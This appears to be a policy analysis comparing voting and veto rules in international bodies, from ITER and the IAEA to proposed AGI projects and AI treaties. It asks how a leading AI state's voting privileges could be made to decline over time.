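China, Russia, India, the United States and Europe have all accepted weighted votes in ITER, the fusion project in southern France. But every member keeps a veto over the matters most likely to divide them. Forethought lists these as the budget, new members, the weighting system itself, the choice of Director-General, changes to cost sharing and amendments.

Russia stayed in ITER after invading Ukraine in 2022 and continued to deliver components. The voting rules are probably only part of the reason. Members contribute mostly equipment built by their own companies, all of them share the results, and a member that leaves still owes its part of the construction costs. ITER also doesn't inspect anybody or restrict research elsewhere, so it is better evidence that rivals can build something together than that they will accept oversight.

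### What rivals have kept for themselves

The three oversight bodies that have actually been set up allow majorities to decide a good deal, but not everything:

| Body | Finding facts | Changing the basic rules | Punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Majority of votes cast on the board | Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, all five nuclear powers must agree | Board can end assistance; Security Council decides on sanctions, with a veto |
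| OPCW | Challenge inspection unless three quarters of the Council object | One vote against defeats an amendment | Two thirds can suspend a member's rights; Security Council decides on sanctions, with a veto |
| Seabed Authority | Council supervises companies with its contracts | Council and Assembly must both approve | Council can act against contractors; no power over states outside |

Rivals have accepted majority votes most readily where the result would not force them to give up something they valued. The nuclear powers let the IAEA's board judge other countries' programmes. The United States and Russia allowed inspectors to watch them destroy their own chemical weapons, but they had already agreed between themselves in 1990 to destroy most of them, and both still had nuclear weapons. Baruch proposed that a majority supervise the removal of a weapon that a great power considered essential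 to its security, and no majority has ever done so.

The voting rule alone does not predict who will join. Russia and China stayed in the OPCW after losing important votes, while the United States stayed out of the Seabed Authority despite a guaranteed seat and a good chance of blocking decisions it disliked. Leaving the OPCW would have made Russia and China look guilty and ended their access to its inspections of others. The United States has so far lost little by staying out of the Seabed Authority.

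Separating inspection from punishment also does not resolve Baruch's worry about time. The IAEA's board first found Iran in breach of its obligations in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The first sanctions followed in December, 15 months after the finding. Baruch thought a state that seized a plant could build a bomb there in less time than that.

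## Which voting rules have been proposed for international bodies on advanced AI?

Proposals for international control of advanced AI differ on how much power the leading AI states should have. One would give the United States a majority of the votes, another would give the United States and China each a veto, and a third would give each of them one vote in a council of 15. Governments have adopted none of these plans. The AI bodies they have created so far mainly advise, discuss and organise cooperation.

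### A plan with an American majority

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that a group of countries jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The author modelled the plan on Intelsat and expects many of its details to be wrong. The project would have nine founding members. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence with one another, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to making advanced chips. Members would stop training the most powerful models outside the project.

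Votes would follow equity, which the plan divides as follows:

- 52% for the United States;
- 15% for the other eight founders together;
- 10% for all countries "in good standing", meaning those that agree not to train such models themselves;
- 23% for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, though only countries could vote.

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Every other member would have a Banzhaf index of zero, however much equity it bought. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include what goals and limits the project builds into its models, when it deploys a model, and whether it releases the weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

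The United States could block any major decision alone, because the other founders would have only 48% of the votes. Any four founders could also block one, however few votes they had, so the four chip-making countries could stop a decision that the United States and its intelligence partners all wanted. The eight smaller founders would average less than 2% of the votes each, so most of their influence would come from this four-founder rule. If they divided their 15% of the equity in proportion to GDP, New Zealand would have well under 1%, too little for a seat on the board, but it would count as much as Germany toward the four founders needed to block a decision.

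If all the equity carries votes, the United States needs another 14.67 percentage points to reach two thirds. The other founders have 15, so all nine founders together could pass a major decision with 67%, a third of a point more than necessary. China could join as an ordinary member. Even if it bought the whole 23% and won over every country in good standing, they would have 33% of the votes, just too few to block a major decision without a founder's support.

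Most countries would therefore have little or no influence, and Forethought concedes that this is unjust to most of the world's population. Taiwan, which makes many of the most advanced chips, would not be a founder, because its exclusion might make China more willing to join. Taiwan could still invest under the name Chinese Taipei. Countries that trained large models without permission would lose all AI-related trade with members.

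### When equity carries no votes

The plan does not settle whether equity without votes counts towards the total. If companies bought all of the 23% and their equity did not count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, enough to reach two thirds alone. The same question applies to the 10% for countries in good standing, because those countries need not be members and the plan lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership.

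| Equity that counts in the vote | American share of votes | Further points needed for two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All of it, with the 23% sold to countries | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% | 8.0 |
| All except the 23%, sold to companies or still unsold | 67.5% | None |
| Only the founders' equity | 77.6% | None |

In the third case, whether the United States gets two thirds depends on who buys the 23 points. If countries in good standing can vote, companies would have to buy at least 22 of the points. If those countries can't vote, 12 would be enough.

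Selling the equity in stages is a likelier way to reach the same result. If unsold equity carries no votes, the United States would start with at least 67.5% of the votes and fall below two thirds once other countries had bought slightly more than one percentage point of the equity. If countries in good standing had no votes, it would keep two thirds until others had bought more than 11 percentage points. The project might make its most important choices in those early stages, as Intelsat did when it chose its satellite.

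While the United States had two thirds of the votes, its only constraint on major decisions would be the need for five other founders to agree. There are 93 sets of founders that include the United States and at least five others. The United States is decisive in all of them, and each of the other eight founders is decisive in 35. By the Banzhaf index, the United States would have 25% of the voting power and each of the others 9.4%. Together, the eight smaller founders would have three quarters of the power, although none of them would have a veto.

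The draft treaty in the appendix to Forethought's note leaves out the founders' count and requires only two thirds of the votes. Under that text, the United States could begin with the power to make every major decision alone. The draft also has a longer list of major decisions, which includes:

- choosing the company that develops the AI;
- excluding a country that wants to join;
- deciding whether a non-member is in good standing;
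- enforcing the agreement;
- amending the treaty, including the clause that makes it temporary.

The omission may be a slip in a rough draft, but it would remove the other members' last formal check. Drafters could restore the check by adding the founders' count to the treaty. They could also require two thirds of all equity, whether or not it carries votes. The United States would then always need 14.67 points from other countries, even if companies held the whole 23%.

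Members would need the project's approval to train a model using more than 10^27 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. The draft doesn't list this approval as a major decision, so the United States, which would control ordinary decisions, could presumably decide alone which of its partners might train a model that large.

The plan adds two physical safeguards in case the United States tried to seize the project. Half the data centres would be on American soil, but leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. If any one founder could use a kill switch alone, that founder would have a stronger veto than the voting rules give it. The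 author doubts that the United States would accept this and mentions a milder version, in which each founder could destroy only its own chips. The draft treaty contains neither safeguard.

### Would the United States and its allies agree?

Forethought argues that the plan is feasible because the United States would probably dominate AI without it, through its companies or a government project, and would therefore refuse any plan that gave it less than this one. US control over ordinary decisions would also let the international project act quickly. In return for accepting limits on major decisions, the United States would share the costs, gain access to foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips.

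Allies could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment, close their markets to American AI products or build a project of their own. The author thinks these threats need not be very credible, because the plan asks the United States to give up so little. The allies would join because they would otherwise have almost no say over AGI. Gruber calls this "go-it-alone power".

Forethought's earlier study of Intelsat gives some support to the claim that allies have leverage, since it finds that the United States depends more on them for AI than it did for satellites. But it notes that AI also has higher stakes and more important military uses. The United States could not separate its military interests from an AI project as easily as it did from Intelsat. The founders' count would restrain the United States on the decisions it cares about most, whereas leading states have usually kept a veto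 over such decisions and accepted being outvoted on lesser ones.

Funding is another difficulty. Founders would invest in proportion to their equity. The author expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so each percentage point of equity would cost about $10 billion, and the American share about $520 billion. Congress held up even the 2010 IMF reform, which did not increase total American commitments. If the agreement were a treaty, the Senate would also have to consent.

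According to Forethought, American leaders would accept much higher costs if they expected AI to start improving itself very rapidly, and the allies' threats would become more plausible. If they saw AI as comparable to electricity or the internet, cost-sharing would matter more and an international project would be less likely. The author thinks something close to the second scenario is more likely, and has become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable since first writing the note. The plan is therefore best read as preparation for a sudden political change.

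### One vote among fifteen, or one of two vetoes

Other proposals aim to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans, often called superintelligence. One is the draft treaty that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its Article III would create a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat but no veto. The treaty's members would elect the other ten for two-year terms, with seats distributed by region.

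Two months after the book came out, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, proposed a very different council. The draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would at first give the council only two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree to every decision.

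| | Council of 15 | Council of two |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions | Majority | Both must agree |
| Approving a short-notice inspection | Majority | Both must agree |
| Keeping an emergency change in force after 30 days | Majority | Both must agree |
| Appointing the head of the technical staff | Two thirds | Both must agree |
| Who pays | All parties, on a scale based on the UN's | The council's members |

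In the council of 15, eight votes would carry an ordinary decision if everyone voted. The ten elected members could outvote the permanent five on anything, even appointments, which need ten votes. The United States and China together would have two votes and could not block any decision. Under the draft, members must seek consensus first but may vote after 24 hours. Ten members make a quorum, so as few as six could pass a decision.

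No great power has accepted such terms for a technology it considers essential to its security. When the United States offered to give up the veto in 1946, it could count on a friendly majority, which it could not do in a council with ten elected members drawn from all regions.

Scher and colleagues defend the two-member council on the grounds that no agreement can work without the United States and China, which currently lead in AI, and that a small council can change the rules quickly. The council could later admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI, but each new member would gain a veto, which would make decisions harder.

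Their draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations. Under the veto, a deadlock would leave this ban in place, so a state that wanted to relax it would need the other's consent. The head of the technical staff could lower the limit immediately in response to a new danger, but a deadlock would end that change after 30 days because both governments would have to approve keeping it.

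According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), American and Chinese inspectors at the site would also both have to approve any training run above a lower limit of 10^22 operations. Either country could therefore stop a project in the other that the treaty allowed. This power is much more intrusive than a vote in a council, and either side might use it to slow the other's commercial work.

The rule on inspections is weak by comparison. MIRI cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as the model for its challenge inspections, but that convention gives the accused government no vote. In the two-member council, the accused government could block an inspection by refusing consent. The draft partly makes up for this by committing both governments to use their own intelligence services to check compliance, which requires no vote.

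Enforcement would not depend on a vote either. If a party had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, it could respond with trade restrictions and, in an extreme case, a cyberattack or a military strike on the facility. The council would review whether an attack was necessary and proportionate. A veto would protect the United States or China from an adverse finding by the council, but not from action by the other. Acting without a vote removes the delay that worried Baruch, but it also leaves each government to decide for itself when force is justified, which creates a risk of war that the Security Council's veto was supposed to reduce.

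All other parties would have no vote, though the council could invite some of them to take part in its discussions. A conference would review the agreement every three years, but amendments would need only the council's consent. A party could withdraw after 12 months' notice, and during that year the council could act to ensure that the party did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

So the agreement would give these states neither a veto nor the easy exit that Daßler and colleagues would expect them to want in place of a veto. Scher and colleagues expect most states to join anyway once they understand the dangers. The coalition could offer them security and access to AI infrastructure, or impose sanctions on them if they refused. That may be realistic if Washington and Beijing ever agree, but the other states would be joining because they had little choice.

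### Institutes, early joiners and shareholders

Some proposals would leave the main decisions to technical bodies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that a network of national AI safety institutes should oversee the development of models above a set computing threshold, with the power to pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. A government's influence would depend on how many institutes had to agree to a pause. If one were enough, every country with an institute could stop development anywhere. If a majority were needed, the leading AI states could be outvoted. If all had to agree, the country whose company was under investigation could prevent a pause.

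*A Narrow Path*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a treaty that would begin with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. Writing the ban into the treaty leaves fewer decisions to a vote, but someone still has to judge which models it covers.

*Harnessing AI* is a proposal on the website of Rufo Guerreschi, a campaigner who helped found the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI. It would encourage countries to join by giving early members temporary economic and voting advantages. The United States and China could join at any time, but whichever joined first would have its membership suspended until the other joined.

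The suspension is meant to reassure each superpower that the other cannot take over the organisation in its absence. It would also let each of them stop the other from voting by staying away, so neither would have much reason to join first. Smaller states could meanwhile run the organisation, but they would have no authority over the two countries that lead in AI.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would rely on shareholders instead of a new international organisation. In his "open global investment" model, private companies would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments around the world could buy shares. The government of the country where a company is based would regulate it. Bostrom sees this as something like a double veto, because a company could proceed only if both its leadership and the host government approved.

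Foreign governments would have no veto in this model, only the votes that came with their shares, which might be few. If a founder's shares carried ten votes each and everyone else's carried one, a founder with 10% of the shares would have 53% of the votes, so the rest of the world could not outvote the founder even if it owned all the other shares. The United States, where most of the leading companies are based, would keep its power to block those companies without buying any shares.

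The model is easier to adopt than a treaty because it builds on existing companies and law. Critics object that it would legitimise enormous gains for founders and early investors, some of whom they blame for increasing the danger. Bostrom replies that governments could tax very large gains. Taxes could spread the money more fairly, but they would not give other countries a say in what the companies build.

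### What governments have actually created

China has gone furthest towards creating a new international organisation for AI. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment*, 2026). The organisation will have its headquarters there and stands outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The founders do not include the United States or any EU member.

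Seven more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026). By 9 November there were 38 founding members, according to a Chinese spokesman quoted by Yicai, a business news service. China's legislature had approved the agreement three days earlier, and the spokesman said China was the first to ratify. The Russian government has also accepted the agreement, according to the news agency Tatar-inform.

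The ministry's account describes the organisation's aims but gives no voting rule. China's earlier institutions set no consistent precedent, since it obtained a blocking share in the AIIB but an equal share in the New Development Bank. Blake and Payton's data suggest that equal votes or consensus are more likely here, and an organisation that sells no shares has no obvious basis for weighting votes.

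If each of the 38 founders had one vote, China would have 2.6% of the total. It would need 19 partners to pass a decision by simple majority, and 12 to block one that required two thirds. China might accept such terms because the organisation does not seem designed to restrict anyone's AI. The spokesman said the organisation would concentrate on practical cooperation and on building the abilities of developing countries. As host and founder, China could also have large informal influence over the staff and programme.

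UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and told the conference that followed, "Every nation needs a seat at the table", according to *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by the Kenyan broadcaster KBC. But a seat could mean a vote, a right to speak or only an invitation.

The UN's AI bodies mainly offer the right to speak. In Resolution 79/325 of August 2025, the General Assembly set the terms for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. An earlier draft of those terms, UN (2025), limited both to non-military AI. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals rather than government representatives. They assess evidence but cannot give orders to states or companies. The dialogue lets governments and others exchange views.

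The Assembly appoints the panel's members by vote. In February 2026 it approved the first 40 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Although the United States is the leading AI state, it could neither carry nor block the decision, but the decision placed no obligation on it beyond paying its share of the UN's budget.

The United States and China announced a bilateral dialogue on AI in September 2026. Such talks have no voting rule, and either government can end them by staying away. MIRI lists secure channels between senior AI officials as an early step towards its proposed agreement, well before binding limits and a joint council. The two governments can open these channels without giving each other a veto.

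## Could a leading AI state's voting privileges be made to decline?

Forethought's plan would give the United States 52% of the votes in a joint AGI project, but only for an interim period. Under the draft treaty, members must make permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner, so the 2045 date would matter only if AGI came after 2040.

The draft has no rule for a missed deadline. Amendments need two thirds of the votes, so the United States could block new terms and argue that the old ones still applied, as they would have in Intelsat. For the American share to fall at that point without American consent, the treaty would have to fix later shares in advance, or at least set a default that the United States would want to avoid.

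### What could trigger the decline

A calendar date is the hardest trigger to dispute, but drafters have to choose it before they know how fast AI will develop. The leading state can also use its last months of control to make decisions that outlast that control, such as long appointments or the release of a model's weights. The treaty could end such appointments on the same date, but nobody can recall published weights.

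A capability milestone adjusts to the pace of progress, but someone has to judge when a developer has reached it. Microsoft and the AI company OpenAI tied parts of their partnership to such a milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how their test for it changed. In 2019 OpenAI offered to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, with only a broad definition of AGI. A later agreement reportedly required systems able to earn about $100 billion in profits. Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until an expert panel verified AGI. Six months later the companies dropped the milestone. Microsoft (2026) says the payments now run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and cites greater predictability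 as a benefit.

States would have more at stake than these companies and no court to settle the dispute. In Forethought's draft, the five-year period starts when AGI arrives, so the United States would benefit from a late finding that it has arrived and the other members from an early one. If necessary, an expert committee would decide whether AGI had arrived. The draft does not list the committee's appointment as a major decision, so the United States could presumably choose the experts by itself.

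Governments would have room to dispute test results. In September 2026 OpenAI declared the start of the AGI era after its GPT-6 Astra model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a system learns unfamiliar games (The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*). That score came from a set-up with memory features designed by OpenAI. In the test's standard set-up the same model scored 62.7%, and the foundation that runs the test declined to call it AGI (ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). A government that wanted to postpone the milestone could report the lower score.

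The experts would also need access to models that companies have not released. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic in 2026 and saw results from such models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic then removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful. A state that was about to lose votes could similarly withhold evidence by invoking trade or military secrets.

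A treaty could also tie votes to use or contributions, as Intelsat did, but this might increase an AI leader's share unless the treaty capped it. If members measured use by computing power, queries or revenue, the leader could raise its own figures by running more AI agents. If AI made the leader's economy grow faster than others, it could also afford to contribute more.

New members dilute a leader's share more and more slowly. If a leader has 52 of 100 votes, newcomers with four votes would end its ability to win simple-majority votes alone. Ending its veto would take 56 new votes under a two-thirds rule and 247 under an 85% rule. Forethought's draft prevents this dilution, because newcomers buy from a reserved 23% of the equity and the founders' shares stay the same. Excluding an applicant is a major decision, so the United States could not exclude an opponent by itself, but it could stop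 the other members from excluding a friend.

Privileges could also lapse unless members renewed them. The result would depend largely on whether the leader could vote on its own renewal. If renewal needed two thirds of all votes, a leader with 52% would need less than 15 of the other members' 48 percentage points. If only the other members could vote, it would need 32. The leader could still promise them chips or access to models in return for their votes, or combine the renewal with something they wanted, as The Trade Desk's founder did with his shareholders.

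### A falling share needs a fixed threshold

If a leader starts with 52% of the votes and the treaty takes away three percentage points a year, the leader will lose some of its powers much sooner than others.

| Power | Share needed | When the leader loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Carry a simple majority alone | More than 50% | After 1 year, at 49% |
| Block a two-thirds decision | More than 33.3% | After 7 years, at 31% |
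| Block a 75% decision | More than 25% | After 9 years, at 25% |
| Block an 85% decision | More than 15% | After 13 years, at 13% |

If members raised the voting threshold from two thirds to 85% in the sixth year, the leader would be able to block decisions for six years longer than planned, even though its share of the votes fell on schedule. The United States has kept its power to block IMF decisions in this way. Scheduled cuts to the leader's vote share therefore do little to limit its blocking power unless the treaty also fixes the threshold.

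In Forethought's draft, members with two thirds of the votes could change both the threshold and any schedule for the decline. The leader would find this easiest at the start, when it could reach two thirds with the other founders' votes alone. A safer treaty would let members lower the threshold by an ordinary amendment but require every founder's consent to raise it or to slow the decline.

The effect also depends on who receives the leader's lost votes. If they all went to countries outside the founding group, the leader and the other eight founders would together keep a majority for five years, by which point they would have 52% of the votes. If the lost votes went to close allies, that majority could last much longer.

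A leader can also remain powerful if the other votes are scattered. After five years, it would have 37% of the votes. If 21 other members had 3% each, the leader's vote would decide a simple-majority question in more than 99% of the possible combinations of the others' votes, by Banzhaf's method. After 13 years, with 13% against 29 members with 3% each, it would still do so in 54%. The others could outvote the leader after the first year, but only if enough of them voted together.

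### The growing-leader objection

In its study of Intelsat, Forethought raises the main difficulty with copying that bargain. If American dominance in AI increases over time, the United States may be less willing to give up later influence for early control. The full argument has five steps:

1. A leader gives up future votes only for something it wants sooner.
2. In 1964 the United States expected its technological lead to shrink. It promised to renegotiate privileges that it expected to find harder to defend anyway.
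3. A leader in AI may expect its lead to grow, because AI can help to build better AI.
4. It therefore has less need of other states' help now and more to lose by selling its future votes.
5. When the time comes to give up those votes, it may be strong enough to break its promise safely.

The last step follows from Maggi and Morelli's model, in which other members cannot punish a state severely if it would do well without them. If the leader's prospects without the other members improve enough, the threat of punishment will no longer be enough to make it keep a promise that it would keep today. A leader that expects to reach this point soon has less reason to comply even before then, because it has fewer rounds of cooperation to lose.

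The third step is the most uncertain. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the leading project's power will depend on how fast AI improves, for how long, and how little the project relies on outsiders. METR's November 2026 report, which offers some evidence on speed, found that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. But this compares Anthropic only with its own past, and the United States will not necessarily pull further ahead if Chinese developers speed up as much.

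The fourth step also leaves out some reasons a leader might have to bargain. In a separate note proposing a convention on very rapid AI progress, Forethought argues that talks would reduce the risk that rivals steal model weights, cut off supplies or attack first. Politicians might also fear that such rapid change would threaten their own position, and the gains might be so large that the leader would lose little by sharing them. These are good reasons to negotiate but weaker reasons to accept being outvoted later, because the leader might get the same security by sharing profits and keeping its votes.

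### Five years of AI progress

The interim period may also be too long. METR measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take humans. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports estimates of four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. These estimates imply that the length doubled about every 4.7 months. If it doubled every four months, a five-year term would span 15 doublings, a roughly 33,000-fold increase. Even the 27 months that Intelsat's members spent negotiating their permanent rules would span nearly seven doublings.

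These figures do not support precise forecasts. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, and one of its researchers called the measurement "extremely noisy". Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that OpenAI's internal data show much slower growth on real research tasks, which are less tidy than test questions. If progress does slow, the opposite problem arises, because a treaty that took effect in 2027 could leave the United States with a majority for 18 years while AGI was still being developed.

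Forethought's two proposals would hold negotiations at very different times. The draft treaty allows interim rules to last until five years after AGI, when the United States might no longer need its partners. The proposed convention would meet at the start of rapid AI progress, ideally while no country was far more powerful than the rest and conventional threats were still effective. Experts would decide when that point had come, using technical tests and data on investment and the economy. The United States would commit in advance to pause advanced development for a month and hold the talks. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too, but Forethought expects the United States would still make the main decisions.

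This suggests that the decline in voting privileges should start before AGI, with its steps set in the treaty. An early trigger has its own risk, as a reader of the note pointed out, because experts might declare the threshold crossed when AI had passed some test, even though progress wasn't accelerating sharply. Experts might also declare it too late. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a METR researcher who thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

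### Holding a leader to its promise

The best answer to the growing-leader objection is that the United States cannot yet build advanced AI alone. It relies on TSMC in Taiwan for chips and on ASML in the Netherlands for the machines that make them. But Forethought notes that this dependence could end if the United States developed its own chip industry or owned enough chips to build AGI.

The plan would also use up much of this leverage early, because suppliers might guarantee the United States a certain number of chips in exchange for founding the project. They could protect themselves better by delivering chips and equipment in stages, each conditional on the agreed fall in American votes. Taiwan would have to cooperate, although the plan does not make it a founder.

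Shared physical control could help after the chips were delivered. If six of the nine founders had to agree before anyone could decrypt a model's weights, the other founders could refuse to unlock a new model until the United States had given up votes on schedule. This works only if nobody can copy the weights once a data centre is using them. The United States might also train a replacement with the half of the computing power on its own soil. Kill switches could stop or delay that training, but using one on American territory would be an extreme response to a dispute over three percentage points. Forethought's Intelsat study leaves open whether members could enforce any commitment against a state that had gained a decisive advantage.

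Governments might still agree early, while they are unsure who will lead. A rule that no member may hold more than 40% of the votes would restrict the United States now, but would also protect it if China overtook it. Uncertainty also makes such promises easier to make. The reader of Forethought's note suggested that some countries might offer larger concessions because they never expected to have to make them. That would help to get signatures, but a government that had not taken its promise seriously would be more likely to break it.

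Domestic law could add some protection. If Congress wrote the schedule into a statute, a president could not simply ignore it. But a later Congress could repeal the statute, and American courts apply a newer statute over an older treaty. The project could instead be a company whose charter made the extra votes expire, so that shareholders could sue to enforce the expiry. This would work only if the court were willing and able to enforce its ruling against the government that hosted half the data centres.

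AI researchers could also act as a check. Forethought suggests that they could agree to keep working after the threshold only if the United States kept its promise to pause, and they could set the same kind of condition for reducing its voting privileges. Anthropic's staff told METR that they still used AI mainly as an assistant, so a strike would hurt AI development today, but less so once AI could do the research without them.

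### What a rival might accept

Allies might accept a temporary American majority because they expect to agree with the United States on most questions. China would have less reason to accept one. As an ordinary member under Forethought's draft, it would give up its independent programme immediately in return for a possible change in the votes years later. The Soviet Union objected to a similar sequence in 1946.

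A falling American share of the votes would not help China much if those votes went to American allies, since China still could not block a major decision alone. If the cut depended on reaching a milestone, China would also have to trust the judgment of experts whom the United States might have chosen, whereas a fixed date would be easier for a rival to check.

Equal blocking rights seem more plausible. Maggi and Morelli's case for giving powerful members a veto would apply to China as well as the United States. The threshold determines how many votes would be left for everyone else. Under a two-thirds rule, the two countries would each need more than a third of the votes to block decisions, leaving less than a third for all others. Under an 85% rule, they would need just over 15% each, and the others could hold almost 70%. But any other group with more than 15% could block decisions too.

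A compromise might give the United States and China 30% each and require 75% for major decisions. Either country could then block a major decision alone but could not pass an ordinary one without support. The remaining members could also block major decisions if they voted together. The schedule in the table would bring the United States close to this level in seven years. But China would probably want the power to block major decisions from the first day, because decisions made in those seven years could settle who controlled the technology.

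Two blocks would also make deadlock likely, so the treaty would have to specify whether training could continue during a deadlock. If it could, the country that was ahead could benefit from refusing every compromise. If training stopped without joint approval, as in Scher and colleagues' draft, the country that was behind could benefit from refusing instead. The United States would probably accept such a rule only if it feared uncontrolled AI more than it valued its lead.
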